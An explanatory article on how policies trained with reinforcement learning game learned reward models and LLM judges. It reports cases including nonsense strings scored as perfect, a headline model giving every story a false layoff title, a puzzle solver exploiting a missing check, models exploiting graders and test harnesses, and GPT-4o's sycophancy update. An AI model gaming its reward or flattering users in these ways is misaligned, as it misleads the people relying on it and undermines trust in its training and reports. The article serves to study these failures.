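# How quickly learned reward models are gamed in reinforcement learning: what practitioners report

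## How reinforcement learning against a learned reward model works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its answers score higher. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT in late 2022, though researchers at OpenAI had worked out most of the method over the previous three years.

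A reward model saves labour by predicting human judgments. Nobody can write a program that computes whether a summary is faithful or a reply helpful, and a training run needs far more judgments than people can give. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected 60,000 human comparisons for summarization, while the training run sampled two million answers from the policy.

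### From comparisons to a score

Labelers read a prompt and several answers and mark which answers are better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labelers rank four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. To build the reward model, the researchers removed a language model's final layer, which predicts the next word, and trained the network to output a single number instead.

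The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, gives that number its meaning. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that people prefer either one is 0.5. With a gap of 1, the predicted probability that they prefer the higher-scoring answer is 0.73; with a gap of 2, it is 0.88, and with a gap of 3, 0.95. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the negative logarithm of this probability over all pairs. A pair has a loss of 0.31 if the answer the labeler chose scores 1 higher than the other. If it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31 and the pair has a larger effect on the weights.

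The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Teams therefore set the zero point by convention. For example, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The formula also sets no maximum score. No score means "perfect", and a policy can keep raising its score after its answers have stopped getting better.

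The labels are noisy. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In the summarization work, a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries, matched labelers' choices between news summaries 66.5% of the time. Labelers matched one another 66.9% of the time. So the reward model predicted one labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have, at least on summaries that nobody had optimized against it.

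### One training step

In each training step, the policy writes one or more answers to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores every finished answer. The training algorithm then converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each answer did than a baseline. One simple baseline is the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. If four answers to one prompt score 2, 1, 1 and 0, their advantages are about 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33. The update changes the policy's weights to make the first answer more probable and the last less probable, while the two middle answers contribute nothing to the update.

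A step is one update of the policy's weights, and a sampling round produces one batch of fresh answers. Sampling is slow, so teams may take several steps on each batch. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives one to four steps per batch as common practice. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in most of the early work, makes this reuse tolerable. It compares the probability of each sampled token under the current weights with its probability when the policy wrote it, and stops pushing that probability once it has moved past a set margin in the desired direction.

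When someone claims that a reward model "breaks after so many steps", it matters whether "steps" means sampling rounds or updates. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each round's batch, with one update per pass, so confusing the two gives a count that is off by a factor of four. Their style tasks used 1,024 answers per round, so two million answers come to about 1,950 rounds, or about 7,800 updates. Their summarization runs used 512 per round, so the same number of answers comes to about 3,900 rounds, or about 15,600 updates.

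### Drift and the KL penalty

Training moves the policy away from the model it started as. To measure how far, teams keep a fixed copy of the starting model, the reference model, and compute the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the two:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

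Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same for the reference model. The formula takes the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over answers sampled from the policy. The result is zero if the two models behave identically, and is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. At 10 nats, a typical answer from the policy is about 22,000 times as probable as it was at the start of training.

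Another way to get a sense of the scale is to draw $n$ answers from the reference model, without further training, and keep the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the resulting drift as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, but not in which direction. A policy can drift in ways that affect neither score nor quality, and Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. KL also isn't proportional to the number of steps. In their runs without a penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the step count, so doubling the steps meant about four times the divergence.

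The usual training objective subtracts the drift from the reward:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The subtracted term is the KL penalty, and its weight $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. Practitioners also use the term KL budget for the amount of divergence they allow in a run. The coefficient controls that amount only loosely. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore used a controller that adjusted the coefficient, by at most 2% at a time, to hold the divergence at a target.

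The objective's exact solution shows how much protection the penalty gives. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, one extra point of score multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, whether the point reflects a better answer or a mistake by the reward model.

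### Why the score and the quality part ways

A reward model is trained on comparisons between answers that earlier models wrote. For InstructGPT, most of the comparison data came from policies that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. At the start of a run, the policy's answers resemble the ones in that data, and the reward model's scores are about as reliable as they were in testing. Each update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, and after enough updates the policy mostly writes answers unlike any that labelers compared. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as one of two prevailing explanations of overoptimization: training keeps querying the reward model on new samples, and the model may give high scores to poor answers outside its training data.

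A reward model underrates some unfamiliar answers and overrates others. These errors don't average out, because the policy learns to stop writing the underrated answers and to write more of the overrated ones. The average error across its output therefore rises even though the reward model has not changed. An absurdly high score for an answer does harm only once the policy samples that answer and the update makes it more likely to recur.

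Gao and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms here, both versions of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the milder one, the score is true quality plus independent random noise. If both follow a bell curve and the noise has a third of the variance of the quality, each four-point increase in score brings a three-point increase in quality on average, so quality keeps rising as long as the score does.

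Quality falls only if the relation between score and quality changes somewhere outside the training data. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. Suppose longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, and the reward model learned that longer is always better. Past some length, answers stop improving but the score keeps rising. There is evidence that reward models do favor length. When labelers improved a summary and made it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Gao and colleagues also report seeing optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. They expect this mechanism to account for most of the decline in quality.

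The reward model's score typically rises throughout the run, while true quality rises for a time, levels off and then falls. Overoptimization is the stage when the score is still rising but quality is falling. Raising the score without improving the answers is called gaming the reward model, or reward hacking. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to score well. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, a set of slides for a course on the book, includes an answer that consists of the word "Javascript" repeated over and over.

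Stiennon and colleagues showed the curve early on with human judges. They trained a range of policies against one reward model, varying the KL coefficient, and asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and under the strongest optimization its scores were anti-correlated with their preferences. Each point on the curve is a separate policy, plotted by KL divergence, so the curve shows that quality eventually declines but not at what step of a training run the decline begins. Gao and colleagues later measured the curve's form, using a large reward model in place of human labelers.

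### Why this is not overfitting

Overoptimization differs from overfitting in how a team can detect it, although people often call it overfitting too, as Stiennon and colleagues do in their figure caption. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples, so it does well on those and badly on new examples of the same task, and a held-out test set exposes it. In overoptimization, as Lambert puts it in the slides, the policy does get better at earning the reward model's score, even on validation data. The score has stopped being a good measure of quality, so a run will still look healthy when the same reward model scores responses to fresh prompts. To see the decline, a team needs another measure of quality, such as human comparisons or a second reward model trained on different data.

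Lambert concludes that the problem is measurement, not generalization. That is right about the policy, but it seems too simple for the reward model, whose failure on unfamiliar answers is a failure to generalize in the ordinary sense. Reward models can also overfit their training data, as Ouyang and colleagues found after a single pass over comparisons that had been shuffled without regard to prompt.

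### Other rewards, and the claim in dispute

A reward model is a network trained on comparisons between answers to predict which ones people (or AI systems standing in for them) prefer. An LLM judge is a language model prompted, without special training, to grade answers, and its grade serves as the reward. A verifiable reward comes from a program, such as one that checks the final answer to a maths problem or runs unit tests on code.

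With a verifiable reward, errors come from gaps in the program rather than from wrong predictions of what people prefer, and according to Lambert, many teams training reasoning models this way turn off the KL penalty. Training against a learned reward model is much more restricted, according to several researchers who do this work. They report that the policy learns to game the score within tens, hundreds or a few thousand steps, and that the team then has to stop the run.

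People disagree about what follows from that. Some conclude that learned rewards are gamed too quickly for serious reinforcement learning, meaning long runs that keep producing new ability. A remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did much to start this discussion. Others accept that the runs are short but consider the limit manageable. They argue that a short run already delivers most of the benefit of RLHF, and that a team can stop early or keep to a KL budget. A third group thinks runs can be made longer by retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons of the policy's latest answers, or by adding penalties for the exploits the policy has begun to use.

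## The view that learned rewards break too quickly for real reinforcement learning

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who was part of the early OpenAI and left the company in 2024, is most often quoted for this view. He set it out in August 2024 in *RLHF is just barely RL*, a post he described as a rant. He summarizes the view in its opening lines: "RL is powerful. RLHF is not."

### The AlphaGo comparison

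DeepMind trained its Go program, AlphaGo, by rewarding it for winning games, and it became better than the best human players. Karpathy asks what would have happened if DeepMind had used RLHF instead. Labelers would pick which of two board positions they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, the team would fit a reward model to this "vibe check" and train the program to play moves that lead to positions the reward model scores highly. He thinks this would not have achieved anything interesting, for two reasons.

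One problem is that the labelers' taste is a poor proxy for winning, because a position can look strong and still be lost. Even a reward model that reproduced their judgments perfectly would only teach the program to reach positions that people like, which seems ill-suited to beating the best human players.

The other reason, which Karpathy considers much worse, is that the program would find adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a network to give a badly wrong output. Some bad positions, unlike any the labelers compared, would get a very high score by chance, and optimization would steer the program toward them. Better labelers would make the proxy less misleading, but the program would still find adversarial examples even if every label came from a perfect player.

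The comparison slightly understates the value of learned evaluations, because AlphaGo did contain a network that estimated who would win from a given position. But DeepMind trained that network on the results of games, and a program that trusted a wrong estimate would lose games it should have won. The RLHF version of AlphaGo has no such correction, because no one determines who won.

Karpathy says both problems carry over to language models, and that he is sometimes surprised RLHF works for them at all. The reward model scores what raters tend to like, which isn't the same as solving the user's problem, and the policy soon learns to game it. His example is an assistant that starts answering many prompts with "The the the the the the", which for some reason gets a very high score from the reward model. The team can add those answers to the reward model's training data with a low score, but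 the policy will find other adversarial examples in the next run. So a team can train for only "a few hundred/thousand steps" before it has to stop.

That figure is a rule of thumb. It spans at least a factor of ten, and he doesn't tie it to a model or dataset or say whether he is counting updates or sampling rounds. DeepSeek's limit of 400 steps falls within his range, but the range is wide enough to include many other limits.

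Karpathy's post also defends RLHF as a net helpful step in building an assistant, mostly because judging is often much easier than writing, which he calls the generator-discriminator gap. An average labeler would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can pick the best of several, and RLHF turns those choices into training signal. He adds that a reward model strong enough to detect when the policy is making things up can penalize it, and so train it to be careful with facts it is unsure of. Neither benefit needs a long training run. The Decoder, in *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities*, reported that Karpathy sees RLHF as a bottleneck and a stopgap. "Bottleneck" is stronger than what he wrote. He complained that RLHF can't do what reinforcement learning did in Go, but he didn't suggest that labs would be better off without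 it.

### The judge that gave full marks to "dhdhdhdh"

Karpathy returned to the subject in October 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, but by then he was complaining about reinforcement learning in general. If a policy makes a hundred attempts at a maths problem with a known answer and three of them reach it, the update makes every token in those three more likely, including the wrong turns. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because minutes of work yield a single number.

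The obvious fix is to grade the work along the way, but it is hard to write a program that decides how much credit a half-finished solution deserves. He says many labs therefore try prompting a language model to do it. He thinks this fails because the judge is also a giant network, and reinforcement learning against it will almost certainly find adversarial examples.

Karpathy describes one such run, in which an LLM judge graded the policy's solutions. Training went well for a while, and then the reward jumped to a perfect score, as if the policy had learned to solve every problem. The solutions began sensibly, with steps like adding two and three, but then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Nothing like this had appeared in the judge's training data, and the judge gave it full marks. Patel suggested that the policy was learning prompt injection, which means inserting instructions into a text to manipulate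 the model that reads it. Karpathy called that description "way too fancy", since the string is just nonsense that happens to score well.

It isn't clear whose training run Karpathy is describing, because he says "we were training" but also that the case "was probably public". He doesn't name the models or say at which step the reward jumped. The numbers come from his general estimate that training against an LLM judge may work for 10 or 20 steps but won't work for 100 or 1,000.

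His 2024 figure of thousands of steps was for a trained reward model, and his 2025 figure of tens of steps was for a prompted LLM judge, so the later figure doesn't correct the earlier one.

Karpathy doesn't explain why the judge is gamed so much sooner than a reward model. He attributes the judge's weakness to its billions of parameters, but that reason applies just as well to a reward model. One possible explanation is that a reward model has been trained on the kind of answers the policy writes early in the run, while a prompted judge hasn't been trained on them. Another is that RLHF runs usually include a KL penalty, and he mentions none for the judge. Both are guesses, and a difference in the size of the steps could also account for part of the gap.

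Patel then asked about training the judge to be more robust. Karpathy expects that labs already do this by adding outputs like "dhdhdhdh" to the judge's training set with a score of zero and training it again. But he says the new judge has adversarial examples of its own, and that "there's an infinity of adversarial examples." He thinks they will probably get harder to find after a few rounds, though he isn't sure because the models are so large.

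A team can use a flawed reward model if its flaws take longer to find than the training run lasts. If each round of patching makes the remaining flaws harder to find, a few rounds might be enough. The existence of infinitely many adversarial examples doesn't settle whether this would work, because that depends on how likely the policy is to find one. This can be tested, and researchers have tried retraining a reward model on known exploits.

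The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, agreed that fixing the examples one at a time won't work, because there will always be another. A team would need to detect automatically when the policy is exploiting one. He doesn't propose a method, and presumes labs have already tried the next ten things that come to mind.

### A headline writer and a word puzzle

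Kyle Corbitt gives a more detailed example, with a training curve. He founded OpenPipe, which trains models for other businesses with reinforcement learning. In a 2025 talk, *How to Train Your Agent*, he said that if a run goes on long enough, the policy will almost always find a way to exploit the measure.

His example is a model he trained to write titles for Hacker News, a site where readers upvote stories. The reward came from a network trained to predict how many upvotes a story would get with a given title, not from a prompted judge. Corbitt had described this network in an earlier blog post, *Using Reinforcement Learning and $4.80 of GPU Time*, where he reported training it on 114,000 stories. It was a learned reward of the kind Karpathy had in mind in 2024, except that it learned from vote counts instead of comparisons between answers.

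Corbitt, who says he spends "way too much time" on the site, thought the titles were getting better for about the first 1,000 steps. Around step 1,200, the score jumped. The policy had begun to ignore the stories' content and give every story the same title, "Google lays off 80% of workforce".

Corbitt told the story again in May 2026 on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*. In this version, the jump came about 100 steps in and Google was laying off 75%, though he said he didn't remember the exact number of steps. The talk's figure of 1,200 is the better one to use, because he gave the talk closer to the event and was showing the curve as he spoke. A year later, his figure differed by a factor of twelve, which is a reason to be careful with any step count recalled from memory.

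The podcast version adds that the average predicted score rose from about 3 to about 180. Suppose the policy writes four titles for a story. Three score 3, and the fourth, the Google title, scores 180. If the baseline for each title is the average of the other three, the Google title has an advantage of 177 and the others have −59 each. The update no longer reflects any differences among the three ordinary titles. Some algorithms rescale these numbers, but the Google title still dominates the update, and after a few such updates the policy writes it far more often.

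This may be why people describe a sudden jump in these anecdotes. An exploit has no effect until the policy happens to write it. If the chance of that is one in a million per answer and each step samples 1,000 answers, the wait is about 1,000 steps on average. With 100 answers per step, it is about 10,000. Training changes these odds in real runs, but the calculation suggests that the step at which a reward breaks depends partly on how many answers the team samples per step, which the anecdotes don't include.

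Unlike with "dhdhdhdh", the reward model may well have been right about the Google title. Corbitt said that such a headline probably would get upvotes, "to be fair". But the reward didn't account for whether the title was true of the story, so this is mainly a case of Karpathy's first problem, the misleading proxy, and less one of adversarial nonsense. Corbitt fixed it easily by adding an LLM judge that gave a title a score of zero if the story didn't support it, and training then went smoothly.

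Corbitt's experience with LLM judges conflicts with Karpathy's 10 or 20 steps. When working with customers, Corbitt says, his team trains for 30 or 40 steps, looks at some of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and rewrites the judge's prompt. They repeat this three to eight times. Then they let the run continue for a few hundred or a few thousand steps until it levels off, and he says they don't really have a problem with reward hacking.

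His experience may not generalize, because his customers mostly train small models for narrow jobs such as phone support or search. A run costs them between a few dozen and a few hundred dollars, so starting again is cheap. He grants that a lab which has spent hundreds of millions is in a different position. He also sells this service. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, bought OpenPipe in 2025, and Corbitt now leads a training team there. He told listeners to bear that in mind when weighing his advice on whether to train a custom model. Because he benefits if reward hacking looks manageable, his account of the failure at step 1,200 is easier to trust than his assurance that such failures rarely cause trouble.

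Another case from the same talk involves no learned reward. An engineer at OpenPipe was training a model on Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which the player sorts sixteen words into four groups of four. The model made no progress until about step 40, when its score rose sharply. The checking program never verified that each group had only four words, and the policy was putting every word in every group. This programmed reward failed at about step 40, while the trained reward model lasted until step 1,200. One pair of runs on different tasks is too little evidence to judge which kind of reward is safer, but it does show that an early failure isn't by itself a sign of a learned reward. The two kinds differ more in what happens after a failure. Adding the missing check removes this exploit permanently, and a program of a few dozen lines has a limited number of others.

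In all of these cases, someone looked at the outputs and saw at once that something was wrong. Corbitt argues that this is typical, because a policy that has found a trick uses it as often as it can, so a random sample will reveal it. The best-known failure in a real product was harder to catch. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert's account of OpenAI's postmortem, the update had added a reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and under reinforcement learning this signal overpowered the main rewards. The flattery was everywhere in the outputs, as Corbitt would predict, but offline benchmarks looked good and users in trials preferred the new model. Expert testers said that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to back them up.

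### Is it "barely" reinforcement learning?

Taken literally, the slogan is wrong. RLHF has a policy that samples actions, a reward for those actions, and an algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely. If a team replaces the reward model with a program that checks maths answers, the update rule can stay the same, and people would readily call the result reinforcement learning. Karpathy's post is also slightly inconsistent. He calls RLHF "just barely RL" in the title, and later writes that it is useful "but it's not RL".

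People were already debating whether RLHF counts as reinforcement learning by May 2024, when Panchenko presented the blog post *RLHF without RL* at a machine learning conference. The post describes one reason for doubt. In RLHF, the environment is the model itself, and no new data comes in during training. The only outside information comes in earlier, when the team fits the reward model. A Go program, by contrast, gets new information from every game it finishes.

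One could reply to Karpathy that the reward model is also part of the environment, since it responds to the policy's answers. That seems right as a definition, but most of his argument still holds. Under this definition, a policy that writes "The the the" has mastered its environment, and the team has to stop the run because the environment was a bad one.

The remaining claim is about how much one can optimize against a reward before higher scores stop meaning better answers. That amount can be measured, and "barely RL" is a colorful way of saying that it is small for learned rewards. The rules of Go allow unlimited optimization, a reward model allows some, and a prompted judge, if Karpathy is right, allows very little.

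Lambert answers a related dismissal, that RLHF is "just style" and only changes how a model presents what it already knows. He argues that style has value to users and that preference training done well improves skills too. His example is Tülu 3, an open model whose preference stage improved its maths, coding and instruction-following. This answers the charge of superficiality well, but it doesn't address Karpathy's argument. The Tülu 3 stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons without running reinforcement learning against a separate reward model, so preference data could be very useful even if a reward model breaks after 500 steps.

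### What verifiable rewards have changed

Karpathy also wrote in the August 2024 post that nobody had yet convincingly shown "production-grade *actual* RL" on a language model in an open domain, at scale. This was a fair description of what was public at the time. The following month OpenAI released o1, which Willison (2025), in a review of the year's developments, treats as the start of the turn to verifiable rewards.

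In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, from December 2025, Karpathy still describes RLHF as a thin, short stage that takes little computation. Training on verifiable rewards allows much longer optimization, and he says it took over computing power that labs had originally meant for pretraining and accounted for most of that year's progress in capability. So within about sixteen months he had the "actual RL" he was asking for at scale, though not yet in an open domain. The contrast with RLHF also supports his diagnosis, because labs ran reinforcement learning for much longer when they had a reward that could withstand more optimization.

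He calls these rewards "non-gameable", but the Connections puzzle shows that they can be gamed. Lambert reports that reward hacking has come back in large runs on verifiable and agentic tasks, where models exploit graders, test harnesses and tools instead of solving the task.

Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* still described verifiable rewards as applied mainly to maths and code, rather than to the open domain. Training recipes from 2026 go further, and reinforcement learning on language models is no longer one brief stage at the end of training. Lambert describes GLM-5, a model from February 2026, as going through reinforcement learning for reasoning, then agentic tasks, then general use. Another model, MAI-Thinking-1, went through three specialist runs, a stage that merged their results, and a final run.

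In 2024 Karpathy gave examples of tasks with no objective reward: summarizing an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about installing a Python package, telling a joke, and rewriting Java code in Python. The last now seems possible to check objectively, because a team can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results. An agent can also at least try the installation and see whether it works. A person or a model still has to judge whether a joke or summary is good, and scoring every answer in a long training run requires a reward model or an LLM judge.

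## The view that short runs are a manageable limit: early stopping and KL budgets

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Tülu 3 models, treats the gaming of learned rewards as an ordinary engineering limit. His textbook and his 2026 lectures are the fullest statement of this view.

Lambert is no more optimistic about reward models than Karpathy is. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the textbook, he calls overoptimization "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF. But he thinks this matters less than Karpathy does, because quality improves before it declines, and a team that stops training before the decline keeps the improvement. In his ninth lecture, Lambert grants that RLHF earned its bad reputation, but adds that the same tools, "used carefully, are now central to modern post-training."

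This only works if the policy improves usefully before the turn and the team can tell roughly where the turn is. Lambert gives no step count for the turn and no formula for when to stop. He and other practitioners instead describe habits for deciding which measurements to watch, which checkpoint to keep, and how tightly to constrain the policy.

### What teams watch

The reward model's score keeps rising after the quality of the answers starts to fall, so a team has to watch something else. The most direct check is to have people choose between an answer from the starting model and one from the current policy. If they prefer the policy's answers in 60% of 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 points, which is small enough to show that training has helped. Finding exactly where quality peaks is much harder, because distinguishing a checkpoint that wins 60% of the time from one that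 wins 58% would take about 4,600 comparisons for each.

Training often doesn't need to stop exactly at the peak. If quality changes slowly around its maximum, stopping fifty steps too late does little harm. If it collapses suddenly, as in Corbitt's run with the Google headlines, anyone who reads the outputs will notice, and the team can go back to an earlier checkpoint. A slow decline in something nobody is measuring is harder to deal with.

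Checking the policy with a second reward model costs less than using human judges. In 2022, Anthropic split its comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized the policy against one model and scored it with both. According to Lambert, improvements in the first model's scores stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples. This test can miss errors that the two models share. If the labelers preferred long answers throughout the dataset, both models will reward length, and both scores will rise as the policy pads its answers.

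It makes sense to track answer length separately, and doing so takes almost no extra work. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets and compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in the reward model's score remained among answers of similar length. On Stack, a set of technical questions, 53% remained, partly because the answers were already close to the length limit. A score that rises along with length is therefore a warning sign, though longer answers can also be better.

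Reading the outputs catches the cruder failures. In the textbook's chapter on regularization, Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer. Teams also plot KL divergence throughout the run. Lambert says a very large value can mean a bug or a broken model.

### Stopping when a benchmark falls

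Kutalev and Markoff (2024), of the company SaluteDevices, describe a simple stopping rule in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*. While training a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO against a reward model, they tested the policy on standard benchmarks, including GSM8K (school maths problems), HumanEval (programming tasks) and MMLU (exam questions). If any score began to fall, they treated that as a reason to stop. The final model's scores were no worse, or only slightly worse, than at the start.

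The rule needs some tolerance for noise, but Kutalev and Markoff don't give a threshold. Suppose a team tracks five benchmarks, and each is as likely to dip as to rise by chance between two checkpoints. At least one will then dip in 31 checks out of 32, even if nothing is wrong, so a team that followed the rule literally would stop almost at once. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so solving one fewer lowers the score by 0.6 points.

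These benchmarks also measure something different from the reward. They show whether the policy is losing skill at maths or programming, but not whether its chat replies are getting better. Kutalev and Markoff checked that separately by comparing the final model's answers with the starting model's on ten types of task. The final model was better on some types and worse on others.

They suspect that the reward model was less accurate on the task types that got worse. They had trained it on answers from other models, and it did poorly on answers from their own. When people preferred the shorter of two answers, it agreed with them less than half the time on seven of the ten task types, and only 34% of the time on summaries. Stopping earlier can't fix this, because on those tasks the reward model already tended to score worse answers higher when the run began. Lambert's view assumes that performance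 on the true objective improves before it declines, and with a reward model this poor, that may not happen for every task.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A team can find the peak in quality after it has passed by saving a copy of the policy at regular intervals, letting the run continue, evaluating the saved copies, and keeping the best one. The extra steps take some computing time, but the team sees the decline before choosing a copy. Meta's Llama 2 team, for example, used evaluations on held-out prompts for early stopping.

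The choice then depends on which evaluation the team trusts. Lambert gives the example of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers passed over checkpoints that did better on chat benchmarks graded by a language model and released one with higher scores in maths, code and reasoning. Lambert thinks such chat benchmarks were easy to inflate. In April 2024, a paper on Direct Nash Optimization reported that a 7-billion-parameter model had beaten GPT-4 on one of them, AlpacaEval, but he says the result didn't carry over to real use. Models had been raising their AlpacaEval scores by writing longer answers, so its maintainers added a correction for length.

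Picking one of twenty checkpoints puts much less pressure on a benchmark than training against it for thousands of updates would, so a flawed benchmark can still be useful for this. But its flaws need to differ from the reward model's. If both favor long answers, the team will tend to pick the most overoptimized checkpoint. In the GPT-4o case, the offline benchmarks looked good, so no stopping rule based on them would have prevented the release.

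### Setting the KL coefficient

Early stopping limits how long a policy trains, and the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference model. Lambert calls the penalty the main tool used in practice against overoptimization, and in *Lecture 10* traces how teams have set its coefficient, beginning with the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019. That controller measured how far the KL divergence was from a target, as a fraction of the target, and capped the fraction at 20%. It then changed the coefficient by a tenth of that fraction, or at most 2% per adjustment, so doubling the coefficient took about 35 adjustments. This is fast enough for a run of thousands of updates, but too slow if the policy finds an exploit and adopts it within ten updates.

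Most teams have since gone back to a small, fixed KL coefficient. Open-instruct, the training code that Lambert links to, uses 0.05. A fixed value is simpler, but teams can't tell from it how much divergence there will be by the end of the run, so they try a few values and compare the results.

Singhal and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.04 as their standard and also tried 0.12. Values above 0.12 kept the policy from learning properly. On WebGPT, raising the coefficient to 0.12 cut the gain in score from 0.82 to 0.20 and the average length from 230 tokens to 120. Language-model judges preferred answers from the 0.12 run to those from the standard run 45% of the time. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these judges may also favor long answers, so it isn't clear how much the stronger penalty reduced quality.

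Another experiment by Singhal and colleagues gives better evidence that the KL penalty helps. They replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length, which the policy could game by padding. On a dataset of chat conversations, the judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 64% of the time, about as often as they did after training with the real reward model. Without the KL penalty, that fell to 51%, although the answers were longer. They think the penalty steered the policy away from repetitive text, to which the reference model assigns low probability, and toward longer, more descriptive answers. The effect was smaller on WebGPT, where the figure fell from 56% to 53%, and close to zero on the technical questions.

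It is less clear whether a KL penalty does anything that early stopping doesn't. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, though training may take more steps to reach that divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like early stopping and gave no better quality at the same divergence. If they are right, a team can use whichever method is more convenient.

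Many teams now leave out the KL penalty when training on verifiable rewards. Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models among the examples. He also worked on TMax, a training recipe for agents that use a computer terminal. A small penalty made collapses less severe in TMax but lowered the reward, so the final version has none. Lambert says teams are dropping the penalty because verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization, which is a reason to keep it when the reward is a learned model.

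### What a KL budget amounts to

KL budgets vary enormously in size. If the reward model picks the best of 16 answers from the reference model, the divergence is

$$\ln 16 - \tfrac{15}{16} \approx 1.8 \text{ nats.}$$

A policy that has moved 0.3 nats per token from the reference model and writes answers of 300 tokens has a divergence of 0.3 × 300 = 90 nats over a whole answer. A typical token is only about 1.35 times as probable as it was under the reference model, but these factors multiply over the answer, and $1.35^{300}$ is about $10^{39}$. To reach 90 nats by picking the best of many answers, a team would have to sample more answers than it could ever generate.

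Reinforcement learning usually uses much more KL than picking the best of several answers. Lambert says it used about ten times as much in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. A KL budget that is generous for picking the best answer may therefore be very tight for reinforcement learning.

In the training objective, the penalty works as a price. Suppose there is a nonsense string that the reward model scores highly, and that the reference model would write with probability $e^{-50}$. A policy that always gives this string has a divergence of

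$$\ln \frac{1}{e^{-50}} = 50 \text{ nats.}$$

With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for its R1 model, the penalty is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05. The string then has a higher net reward than an ordinary answer if it scores more than 0.05 higher, so the penalty offers hardly any protection. With a coefficient of 0.05, the penalty is 2.5.

The exact solution of the training objective shows how sharp this threshold is. If all ordinary answers have the same score and the coefficient is 0.05, the ideal policy gives the string about 12% of the time when it scores 2.4 points higher than they do, and about 88% of the time when it scores 2.6 points higher. So the penalty blocks exploits whose score advantage is below the threshold but does very little to prevent those above it.

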